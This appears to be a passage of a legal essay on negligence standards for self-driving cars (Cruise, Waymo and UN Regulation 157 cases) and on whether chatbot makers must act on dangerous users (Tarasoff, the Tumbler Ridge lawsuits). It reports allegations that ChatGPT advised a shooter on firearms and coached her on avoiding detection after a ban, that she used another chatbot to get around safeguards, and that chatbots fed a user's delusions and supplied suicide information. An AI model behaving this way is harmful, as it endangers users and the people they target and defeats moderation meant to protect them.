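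Courts should also look back at the victim's earlier mistakes, because a victim should no more benefit from them than a company should benefit from its bad brakes. James complained that courts following *Loach* looked back only at the defendant's mistakes. In *Alford v Magee*, which involved a collision between a car and a motorcycle, the trial judge described an argument that the motorcyclist had been riding too fast to have a last opportunity, so the driver must have had it. The High Court of Australia called this argument untenable because it let the rider's speeding count in his favour.

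Someone else's later negligence does not necessarily end an earlier party's responsibility. In the Australian case *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), as summarized by Legal Helpdesk Lawyers, Chapman caused an accident that left him lying in the road. A doctor stopped to help him, and another driver, Hearse, negligently hit and killed the doctor. Chapman argued that Hearse alone had caused the death. The High Court of Australia disagreed and upheld an order that Chapman contribute a quarter of the damages. Although Hearse had the last chance to avoid the doctor, Chapman had created the situation in which a rescuer would be standing in the road.

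The argument against tracing responsibility back to the designer is stronger when a later party learns of the defect and has a real opportunity to correct it. Suppose a manufacturer warns a taxi company that a batch of brakes is faulty and offers free replacements, but the company keeps using the cars to avoid losing a week's fares. Most of the responsibility should move to the taxi company, because it made a new decision knowing the relevant facts. Perhaps all of it should move if the warning was clear and the manufacturer could do nothing more.

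Vasquez knew she was supposed to watch the road, and she is answerable for not doing so. But she had not designed the delay, could not correct the software's classifications, and had no authority to put a second person in the car.

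## How much a self-driving car must do for people who endanger themselves

Self-driving cars regularly have the last chance to save people who make dangerous mistakes, such as pedestrians who cross without looking and drivers who run red lights. Few people deny that the companies behind these cars owe such people some care, but people disagree about whether the companies owe as much care as a careful human driver would take or as much as a machine can.

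### The careful human and the capable machine

William Widen and Philip Koopman, who proposed the ten-second rule for handovers, favour holding the computer to the standard of a human driver. According to their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2023), the computer is negligent if it takes less care than an attentive, unimpaired human driver would in similar circumstances. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they suggest that legislatures make the "computer driver" a legal category and let a manufacturer sued over its driving raise the usual defences about the victim's own fault.

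This requirement is stricter than it seems, because few people drive as carefully as the law requires. Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, describes how courts raised the standard once insurance for drivers became compulsory, because judges felt sympathy for injured people and knew that insurers would pay. In *Nettleship v Weston*, for example, the English Court of Appeal expected a learner to drive as well as a competent motorist.

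The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that suppliers who can show that their machine is safer than a reasonable person should face liability only for negligence, rather than strict liability. Courts would examine what the machine did instead of how the company designed it. As machines improved, courts would compare them with other machines and eventually hold human drivers to the machines' standard too.

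Diamantis (2025) proposes in *Reasonable AI* that an AI system be considered negligent if its injury rate is higher than the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose people drive 90 million miles and injure 4 people per million miles, while automated cars drive 10 million miles and injure 1 per million. The combined rate is 3.7, so a car model that injures 2 per million passes. If automated cars drove 90 million of those miles and people only 10 million, the combined rate would fall to 1.3 and the same model would fail, even though people and automated cars each injured as many people per mile as before.

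The case of the pedestrian who steps out 24 m ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s shows how much these standards differ. Suppose the car is driverless and its software takes 1.2 s to respond, when it needed to respond within 1.14 s to avoid hitting her. The car hits her at 11 km/h. An attentive human driver who took 1.5 s would have hit her at 28 km/h, and a car whose software took 0.5 s would have stopped before reaching her.

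| What a court compares | Is the car at fault? |
|---|---|
| Its reactions with an attentive human's | No, because the human would have hit her harder |
| Its speed with a careful human's | Yes, if a careful driver would have slowed to 10 m/s on that street |
| Its reactions with the best machine's | Yes, because that machine would have stopped |
| Its injury rate with that of all drivers | It depends on the model's record, not on this crash |

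Under Diamantis's measure, companies would know in advance whether they could be found negligent, and would have a reason to release software only if it made people safer overall. The weak point is the last row, because a model with an excellent record could run a red light, hit somebody and still not be negligent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that neither tort law nor criminal law excuses people because of a good record. Somebody who saves 1,000 lives, they write, does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". Although injury rates are a good basis for deciding whether to allow a car on the road, they are a poor guide to whether it drove carelessly in a particular case.

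The human standard has the opposite weakness, because it lets a company leave a machine's abilities unused. If software can react in 0.5 s and its designers add a one-second delay, as Uber's did, it reacts like an attentive human and still meets the standard. A court could avoid both problems by expecting a careful person's foresight before the danger appears, and then the reactions that current technology can provide at a reasonable cost.

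Judges might be able to adopt such a test without new legislation. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general legal principles usually cope with new technology, and that statutes written for one technology tend to lock in early designs and protect large companies. In negligence cases, courts already consider what was reasonable in the circumstances. Without a statute, though, a victim may have to argue about whether software is a driver or a defective product before anyone considers how it drove.

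### Duties written in advance

Engineers need to know in advance what a car must do when it meets a careless pedestrian. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives them a general standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall than they would be without them. The Act therefore combines a human standard like Widen and Koopman's with a concern for total harm like Diamantis's.

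Goudkamp explains that an earlier British statute, from 2018, requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to pay for damage the vehicle causes while driving itself, without proof of fault. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. A careless pedestrian need not show that the car fell below any standard of driving, but the insurer can reduce her damages for her own fault.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, defines a careful human driver in numbers. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads such as motorways, where a common danger is another driver cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk, another 0.75 s to start braking and 0.6 s more to reach full braking of about 7.6 m/s². The regulation's guidance treats a collision as preventable if this driver could have avoided it.

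The model is for cut-ins, but its timings can also be applied to the pedestrian with the phone. At 12 m/s the model driver needs nearly 27 m to stop, so he would hit her at about 23 km/h. By that measure, nobody could have expected the car to avoid her, even if a machine that reacted faster would have done so.

The regulation's main text is stricter. If the other car has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 s, and keeps a steady speed, the system must avoid hitting it whenever:

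time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is how long the cars would take to meet at their current speeds, measured when the other car enters the lane. Suppose a car cuts in at 10 m/s ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s, so the system must avoid a crash if the time to collision is more than 1.18 s, which means a gap of more than 11.8 m. The formula allows only 0.35 s for the system to respond before braking at 6 m/s², although the other car's earlier sideways movement gives it some warning.

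The regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. In the original version, this applied when the car was travelling at up to 60 km/h. These systems may operate only on roads that pedestrians are not allowed to use, so the rule protects people who are almost certainly somewhere they should not be.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, published its own rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They include keeping a safe distance, taking care where visibility is limited, and avoiding any crash that the car can avoid without causing another. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that the rules would prevent all collisions if everybody followed them, and that the car must also try to avoid people who do not follow them. For a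 car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

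If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car first speeds up and then brakes fairly gently.

If both cars are travelling at 12 m/s, with a at 2 m/s², b_min at 4 m/s² and b_max at 8 m/s², a following car that responds in 0.5 s must stay about 18 m back, while one that responds in 1.5 s must stay about 39 m back. The formula therefore lets a car that responds faster follow more closely, which saves road space instead of making a crash less likely. That is acceptable for keeping traffic moving, but it means the formula alone does not make a more capable car safer.

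Mobileye's rule on avoidable crashes requires a car with the last chance to prevent a crash to do so, no matter who created the danger, unless saving one person would endanger another. D'Amato and colleagues reach a similar result from American traffic law. They would have a car first maintain its duty of care to all road users, then actively avoid harm, and then obey the traffic code. The model code that states draw on requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, whatever its other provisions say, so pedestrians keep this protection even when they break a rule.

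Under this approach, the car could cross a solid line to avoid the pedestrian if the next lane was empty, because the law sometimes excuses breaking a traffic rule to avoid injuring somebody. It could not swerve into an oncoming motorcyclist, to whom it also owes care. Koopman and Widen suggest a similar restriction for crashes that the car can no longer avoid. The car could reduce the harm, but not by steering towards anyone who was not already in danger.

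### Crashes that other people start

A company cannot show that its cars meet these duties just by showing that the cars cause few crashes. Koopman and Widen describe an automated car that turned left across the path of a speeding vehicle. It expected the other driver to turn off, as the road markings required. When he carried straight on, the automated car stopped in his lane and they collided. The speeding driver may have been more at fault, but the automated car could have waited for him to pass. Koopman and Widen therefore want safety records to include every crash, whoever was to blame.

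In 2021 Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. When its software replaced the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided the crash in all 52 simulations. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and reduced the severity of four. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

A Waymo study the following year compared the software with a model of a sober, constantly attentive human driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). In reconstructed crashes that somebody else had started, the model human avoided 62.5 per cent and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. By Waymo's estimate, then, an attentive person would have avoided most of the crashes that its software did. Much of the software's advantage over real drivers comes from never looking away.

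Waymo has since driven enough for researchers to count real crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies by Waymo's researchers. In the earlier study, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles, crashes with a reported injury were 80 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and police-reported crashes 55 per cent less frequent. The later study covered 56.7 million miles. It found the largest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

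Human crash rates are hard to measure for such comparisons because people do not report all their crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Self-driving companies, however, had to report even trivial contacts until 2025. Waymo's researchers deal with this difference partly by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total.

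Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, instead removed minor crashes from the self-driving data. The three IIHS researchers read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. They compared these with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways. The mileage came from Waymo, because other companies do not publish comparable figures.

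Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68 per cent. The rates that Teoh and colleagues give for different kinds of crash imply the following totals:

| Kind of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at human rates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 |
| Hit another car from behind | 2 | 22 |
| Another car hit it from behind | 13 | 22 |
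| Side and angle collisions | 23 | 59 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 4 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 |

The two rows for rear-end crashes, which count only those between two vehicles, roughly separate crashes the car starts from crashes others start. Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. The second figure is uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a 65 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase. It still counts against Koopman and Widen's worry that self-driving cars might brake so unexpectedly that other drivers keep running into them.

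The researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor to 54 of the 64 crashes. This fits the idea that other people start most of its crashes, but it does not show how many crashes the car avoided, because nobody reports near misses. The sample also contains too few pedestrians and cyclists to show how well the car protects them. Waymo's 92 per cent figure is stronger evidence on pedestrians, but it comes from the company and counts careful and careless pedestrians together.

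Newer totals are much larger but harder to interpret. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. It counts 648 reported crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. That is about 5.6 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, but the human rate leaves out the roughly half of crashes that people don't report.

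The federal reports also include crashes in which the self-driving car had no chance to act. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report to the government on a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach. According to the report, a human driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle then slid into a Waymo that had already stopped. The cyclist was seriously injured, and the crash went on Waymo's record.

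### Dragged twenty feet

A human driver also started a much worse crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing a street against the signal. She had passed the lane of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and had stopped in the next lane when the human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her back in front of the Cruise car, which was travelling at about 19 mph. It barely slowed before running her over, then stopped.

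The car set off again towards the side of the road with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7.7 mph before its final stop. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions, which is often sensible because a stationary car can cause another crash. One of the car's cameras recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify or track them as a person.

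By the time the pedestrian landed in front of the car, it may have been too late for any driver to avoid her. A careful driver might have avoided her by slowing down earlier, on seeing her stranded in the next lane, in case she turned back. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) lists responding to a nearby accident among the abilities self-driving cars need.

The dragging is much easier to judge, because nobody has to ask what the best machine could do. Almost any attentive driver who had just run somebody over would stay put and look under the car, so Cruise's software fell far below the human standard. Driving off was a new act that added to her injuries, so it would be misleading to say the car merely failed to rescue her.

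While the facts were still under investigation, Koopman and Widen noted that the case might raise a question of comparative fault. The woman had crossed against the signal, and the driver who hit her had created the emergency. But neither of them chose to move the Cruise car once it had stopped, so most of the responsibility for the dragging should fall on the company. A court might find it hard to tell which impact caused which injuries.

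California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay federal regulators $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. In a separate criminal case that year, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

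### A child outside a school

Responsibility for the crash in Santa Monica depends on what the car should have been prepared for before anyone was in its path. At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside was leaving an elementary school where it had just dropped off a passenger. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round to the front of it and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

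Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) said that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the "material safety benefit" of its software.

The claim is plausible, since with braking at 7 m/s², the gap between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to reacting about 0.3 s sooner. But the model assumes that the human was also travelling at 17 mph when the girl appeared. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that a careful and competent driver would have been more cautious before then. He argues that children running out between cars are an ordinary part of school drop-off and that a driver should expect them. He also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that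 young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

At 15 mph instead of 17, a car with the same reactions and brakes would have stopped before it reached her. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes a distance proportional to 15² = 225. If the software took half a second to react, a person who reacted 0.3 s later than it did would also have stopped in time from about 13 mph.

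The car was well within the 25 mph limit where it hit her, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Staying within the limit does not prove that the car was driving carefully, because the model traffic code that D'Amato and colleagues discuss also requires a speed that is reasonable given "actual and potential hazards".

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children nearby, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles. The agency is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution and kept to posted speed limits. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation, and its preliminary account of 3 March did not determine a probable cause.

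The UK Supreme Court faced a similar question in *Jackson v Murray*. The driver could not have stopped once the girl ran out from behind the school bus, but he should have slowed down earlier. If a court took the same view in Santa Monica, Waymo would be at fault for the car's speed, even though the car reacted better than a person would have. The nine-year-old in Santa Monica might still bear some responsibility, although courts expect less care from a child that age than from an adult.

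*Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, is quite sympathetic to holding these cars to the standard of a professional driver but takes the objections seriously. If courts decide only after a crash how cautious the car should have been, every crash can seem to prove that it was not cautious enough. Companies might respond by keeping their cars out of busy streets. A higher standard could also delay the spread of self-driving cars, leaving more trips to drunk or distracted drivers.

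The hindsight objection is weak in this case because anyone could see the school, the queue and the children before the girl appeared. Delay is a more serious objection, but it applies mainly to standards that companies must meet before they can operate. Waymo can keep the rest of its fleet on the road even if it has to pay when one of its cars drives too fast past a school.

The essay recommends firm rules for places where the risk is obvious, such as schools at drop-off time. It also recommends that regulators explicitly promise that a bad outcome elsewhere will not automatically mean the car was at fault. For schools, at least, the extra caution causes little delay. A car that covers 200 m at 12 mph instead of 17 arrives 11 seconds later.

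## Whether a chatbot's maker must act on signs of danger from a user

A driverless-car company puts heavy machines on the street, so it clearly owes some care to the people they might hit. A chatbot company may learn of a user's plan to hurt somebody but have had no part in it. The common law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, so the victim needs another reason why the company had to act. Lawyers look for that reason mainly in a California case about a psychologist and his patient.

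### A threat in the consulting room

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but anyone who looked into it could have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and in October Poddar killed her.

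In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court accepted that people ordinarily have no duty to control someone else's conduct, but it relied on an exception for special relationships, which can create a legal duty to protect someone or to control a third party. The psychologist had no such relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that his relationship with his patient, Poddar, was enough. A therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or who should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

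The campus police detained Poddar and released him, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with either him or her. Having a good opportunity to prevent the killing was not enough to create a duty.

The therapists argued that nobody can predict violence reliably. The majority replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". Justice Mosk agreed that therapists should be liable for ignoring a danger they had recognised, but not for failing to predict one. Justice Clark, dissenting, expected the duty to cause more violence, because patients would stop confiding and therapists would confine people unnecessarily.

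California has since narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood. He then killed one. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened a specific person. Under a 1985 statute, a therapist is liable for failing to protect people from a patient only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

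### Whether a user is like a patient

The comparison with therapy has some force. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and the company keeps a record. It may be the only party that knows of a plan, which on Robert Goodin's account makes the intended victim especially dependent on it. The company can also act easily, for example by closing the account or calling the police. Confidentiality is a weaker objection here than it was in *Tarasoff*, because therapists owe their patients a strict professional duty of secrecy and the court still overrode it.

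Other Californian decisions count against the comparison. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old who killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who are not therapists have no duty to refer a suicidal person to professional help, and that knowing of a danger does not by itself create a special relationship. A chatbot company seems more like those pastors than like a licensed psychologist with a treatment plan.

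The same court did find a special relationship between universities and their students in *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), after one student stabbed another in a chemistry laboratory. It stressed that students depend on the university, that the university has considerable control over the classroom, and that such relationships protect a limited community, not the public at large. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users has no setting like a classroom to control, and a user's victim could be anyone.

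A therapist also meets the patient and can ask questions, while a company sees text from somebody who may be planning a murder, writing a thriller or making a bad joke. This difference shrinks when company employees trained to assess threats have read the conversations. Justice Mosk's version of the duty would fit that situation quite well, since it applies only to a danger that somebody has recognised.

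A duty to act that begins when an employee recognises a danger gives companies a reason to employ fewer people to look for danger. The old last clear chance rule created the same incentive when it exposed a carmaker to liability because its car had detected a pedestrian. A legislature can deal with this by requiring companies to look, which a court deciding a single case cannot easily do.

### The account from Tumbler Ridge

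One especially difficult court case concerns Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged her ChatGPT account, which contained discussions of gun violence. OpenAI shut the account down but did not tell the police, and she opened a second one.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the town's secondary school, where she killed five children, an educational assistant and then herself. She also wounded 27 people, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.

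OpenAI said that month that the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. An apology does not establish that the company had a legal duty, though it may acknowledge a moral failure.

Edelson, the law firm for the first plaintiffs, filed seven suits in California on 29 April, with claims including negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability (Edelson, 2026). Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed another thirty on 2 September. By then OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm suits of all kinds (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). British Columbia sued on 21 September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma,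 complained that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, B.C. attorney general says*).

The plaintiffs allege that in June 2025 a specialist team of threat assessors at OpenAI urged the company to report the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that leaders refused. In the September complaints, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), they call the refusal a "conscious decision" and attribute it to the global affairs team under the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies this, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026).

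If the plaintiffs can prove their account, OpenAI's position resembles that of a therapist who has recognised a danger. If the reviewers saw disturbing talk but no sign of an actual plan, its position is much closer to the one Justice Mosk wanted to protect. The ban does not show which account is correct, because a company can reasonably ban people for violent content without believing they will hurt anyone.

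In December a federal judge in San Francisco rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, and both sides began quoting them. According to ABC News, the plaintiffs' amended complaint of 8 December alleges that ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, advised her on firearms and helped her fix a part for a magazine she is believed to have used. When she mentioned that OpenAI had closed her earlier account over violent content, ChatGPT allegedly coached her on avoiding detection. Its last reply, on the day of the attack, was allegedly about when school shootings tend to happen.

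### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to Canada, arguing that they involve British Columbia's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Which law applies could matter. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose information, even though lawyer-client confidentiality protected it, when there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. The pupils of one school in a small town could well be such a group, whereas under *Thompson*, a threat against nobody in particular is a weak basis for a claim in California. However, *Smith v. Jones* concerned permission to disclose, not a duty to do so.

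In a filing on 6 December, OpenAI argued that it has no legal obligation to warn others about a third party's potential crime. It denies that it had a therapist's duty and points to occasions when ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests or referred her to help. *OpenAI Says Teen School Shooter Used Grok, Other AI Chatbots* (Mekelburg, 2026) reports that she used ChatGPT considerably less in the months before the attack, and that she wrote that she was using Grok, a rival chatbot, to get around OpenAI's safety features. In October 2025 she had asked ChatGPT to compile its memories of her so that she could give them to another AI model.

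ChatGPT's refusals are relevant to whether it was a carelessly designed product, but a bot that refuses ten requests and helps with the eleventh has still helped the user. The refusals also do little to answer the complaint about the police, because a user's repeated attempts to get help with violence are a warning sign whether or not the bot refuses.

Her use of Grok supports a better argument about causation, that a stricter ChatGPT might have changed little because a user turned away by one company can go to another. The same fact weakens the case for relying on bans. A ban stops a company from helping a dangerous user, at least until she opens another account, but the company may also stop seeing what she plans. A report to the police would have been about her, whichever chatbot she used next.

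The plaintiffs would still have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented the killings eight months later. Like the injured person in *Collins v. Shishido*, they need evidence that the missing safeguard would have worked. Officers might have visited, found guns and removed them, or they might have spoken to a calm teenager and left, as the campus police did with Poddar. Much will depend on what the RCMP already knew about her and what it could lawfully have done with a report.

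OpenAI may not have been the last party able to act. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They allege that she advised Van Rootselaar for months, agreed to livestream the attack and agreed not to call the police, even after learning that the first two victims were dead. If this is true, she had a later and clearer chance to act than anyone at OpenAI. But the charge is based on what she allegedly agreed to do, not only on her silence.

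OpenAI has made a similar defence over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people. A woman suing the company alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replies that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and was not obliged to give a warning that might have stopped him. It is harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because it had already banned the account.

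OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment in Florida. A woman whose husband died in the attack argues that free speech does not protect the company's conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. Whatever its merits, a free-speech defence concerns what ChatGPT wrote and does not directly address the complaint that nobody called the police.

### Chatbots that add to the danger

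Most of these suits combine two accusations that the law treats differently: that the chatbot made the danger worse, and that the company failed to stop a danger that already existed. A rough way to separate them is to imagine that the user never had access to the chatbot. If the victim would have been safer, the chatbot contributed to the danger. If the victim would have been in just as much danger, the company at most missed a chance to help.

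Plaintiffs who can prove that a chatbot contributed to the harm do not need to rely on *Tarasoff*, because companies owe ordinary care to people their activities foreseeably endanger. The company may also have a duty to warn. Under Section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who realises, or should realise, that their earlier act has created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent that harm. If ChatGPT did help Van Rootselaar prepare, and OpenAI knew or should have known, the company might have had to alert the police for that reason alone.

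Aiding and abetting is harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's accounts. The companies had given the group the same service they gave everyone else and then mostly did not intervene. Advice tailored to one person's attack would be much closer to assistance, but the plaintiffs would still need to show that OpenAI, and not just its software, had the necessary knowledge.

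The killing of Suzanne Adams is a clearer example of a chatbot allegedly contributing to harm. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Her executor, a bank, alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusional thinking and built on it. A plaintiff in a separate federal suit alleges that it convinced Soelberg his mother was trying to kill him, according to Courthouse News. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because the parallel state proceedings would not resolve all the claims. His ruling therefore did not address what OpenAI owed Adams.

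When the user is also the victim, plaintiffs rely even more on product law. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn. In product law, "failure to warn" means not telling users that a product is dangerous, rather than not telling the police about a dangerous user. Another mother makes the same kinds of claim in the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

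OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In their complaint, his family alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. Both counts could be accurate. Together they suggest that ChatGPT responded to single messages but that nobody responded to the whole pattern.

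In a similar case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product claims about the app's design. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was at fault. The law in the OpenAI cases was also unsettled in May 2026, when Edelson wrote that courts were still working through threshold questions.

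### Ninety real alarms and 100,000 false ones

If courts or legislators did require companies to report dangerous users, companies would first have to find them. Invented numbers show how hard that is. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 100 will plan an attack this year. A detector catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else. It finds 90 planners, but it also flags:

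0.0001 × 999,999,900 ≈ 100,000 innocent users

Only 90 of about 100,090 alarms are real, or roughly 1 in 1,100. The detector is very accurate by most standards, but planners are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than real ones.

A therapist with much worse judgement would raise more useful alarms. Suppose one of her 50 patients is dangerous. She has a 90 per cent chance of recognising that patient, but wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the others. On average she suspects 0.9 dangerous patients and about 2.5 harmless ones, so more than a quarter of her alarms are real. At that rate, the unnecessary warnings may be acceptable. The *Tarasoff* court's answer does not apply to a detector whose alarms are almost all false.

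Human review can screen out most of the users who were wrongly flagged, and it need not be expensive. If each flagged account takes 15 minutes to read, reviewing 100,090 accounts takes about 25,000 hours, or roughly 16 people working full time for a year. Suppose the reviewers pass on 80 per cent of the real planners and 1 per cent of the innocent users. The company could also raise the detector's threshold so that it catches only 60 per cent of planners but wrongly flags just 1 user in 200,000.

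| What the company does | Planners found | Innocent users flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, no review | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Low threshold, then review | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
| High threshold, no review | 60 | 5,000 | 1% |
| High threshold, then review | 48 | 50 | 49% |

The best choice depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose a police visit costs an innocent user 1,000 units of distress and risk, and preventing an attack is worth 1,000,000. If the police succeed half the time, reporting a real planner is worth 500,000 on average. Reporting is then worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real, *p*, satisfies:

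500,000 × *p* > 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

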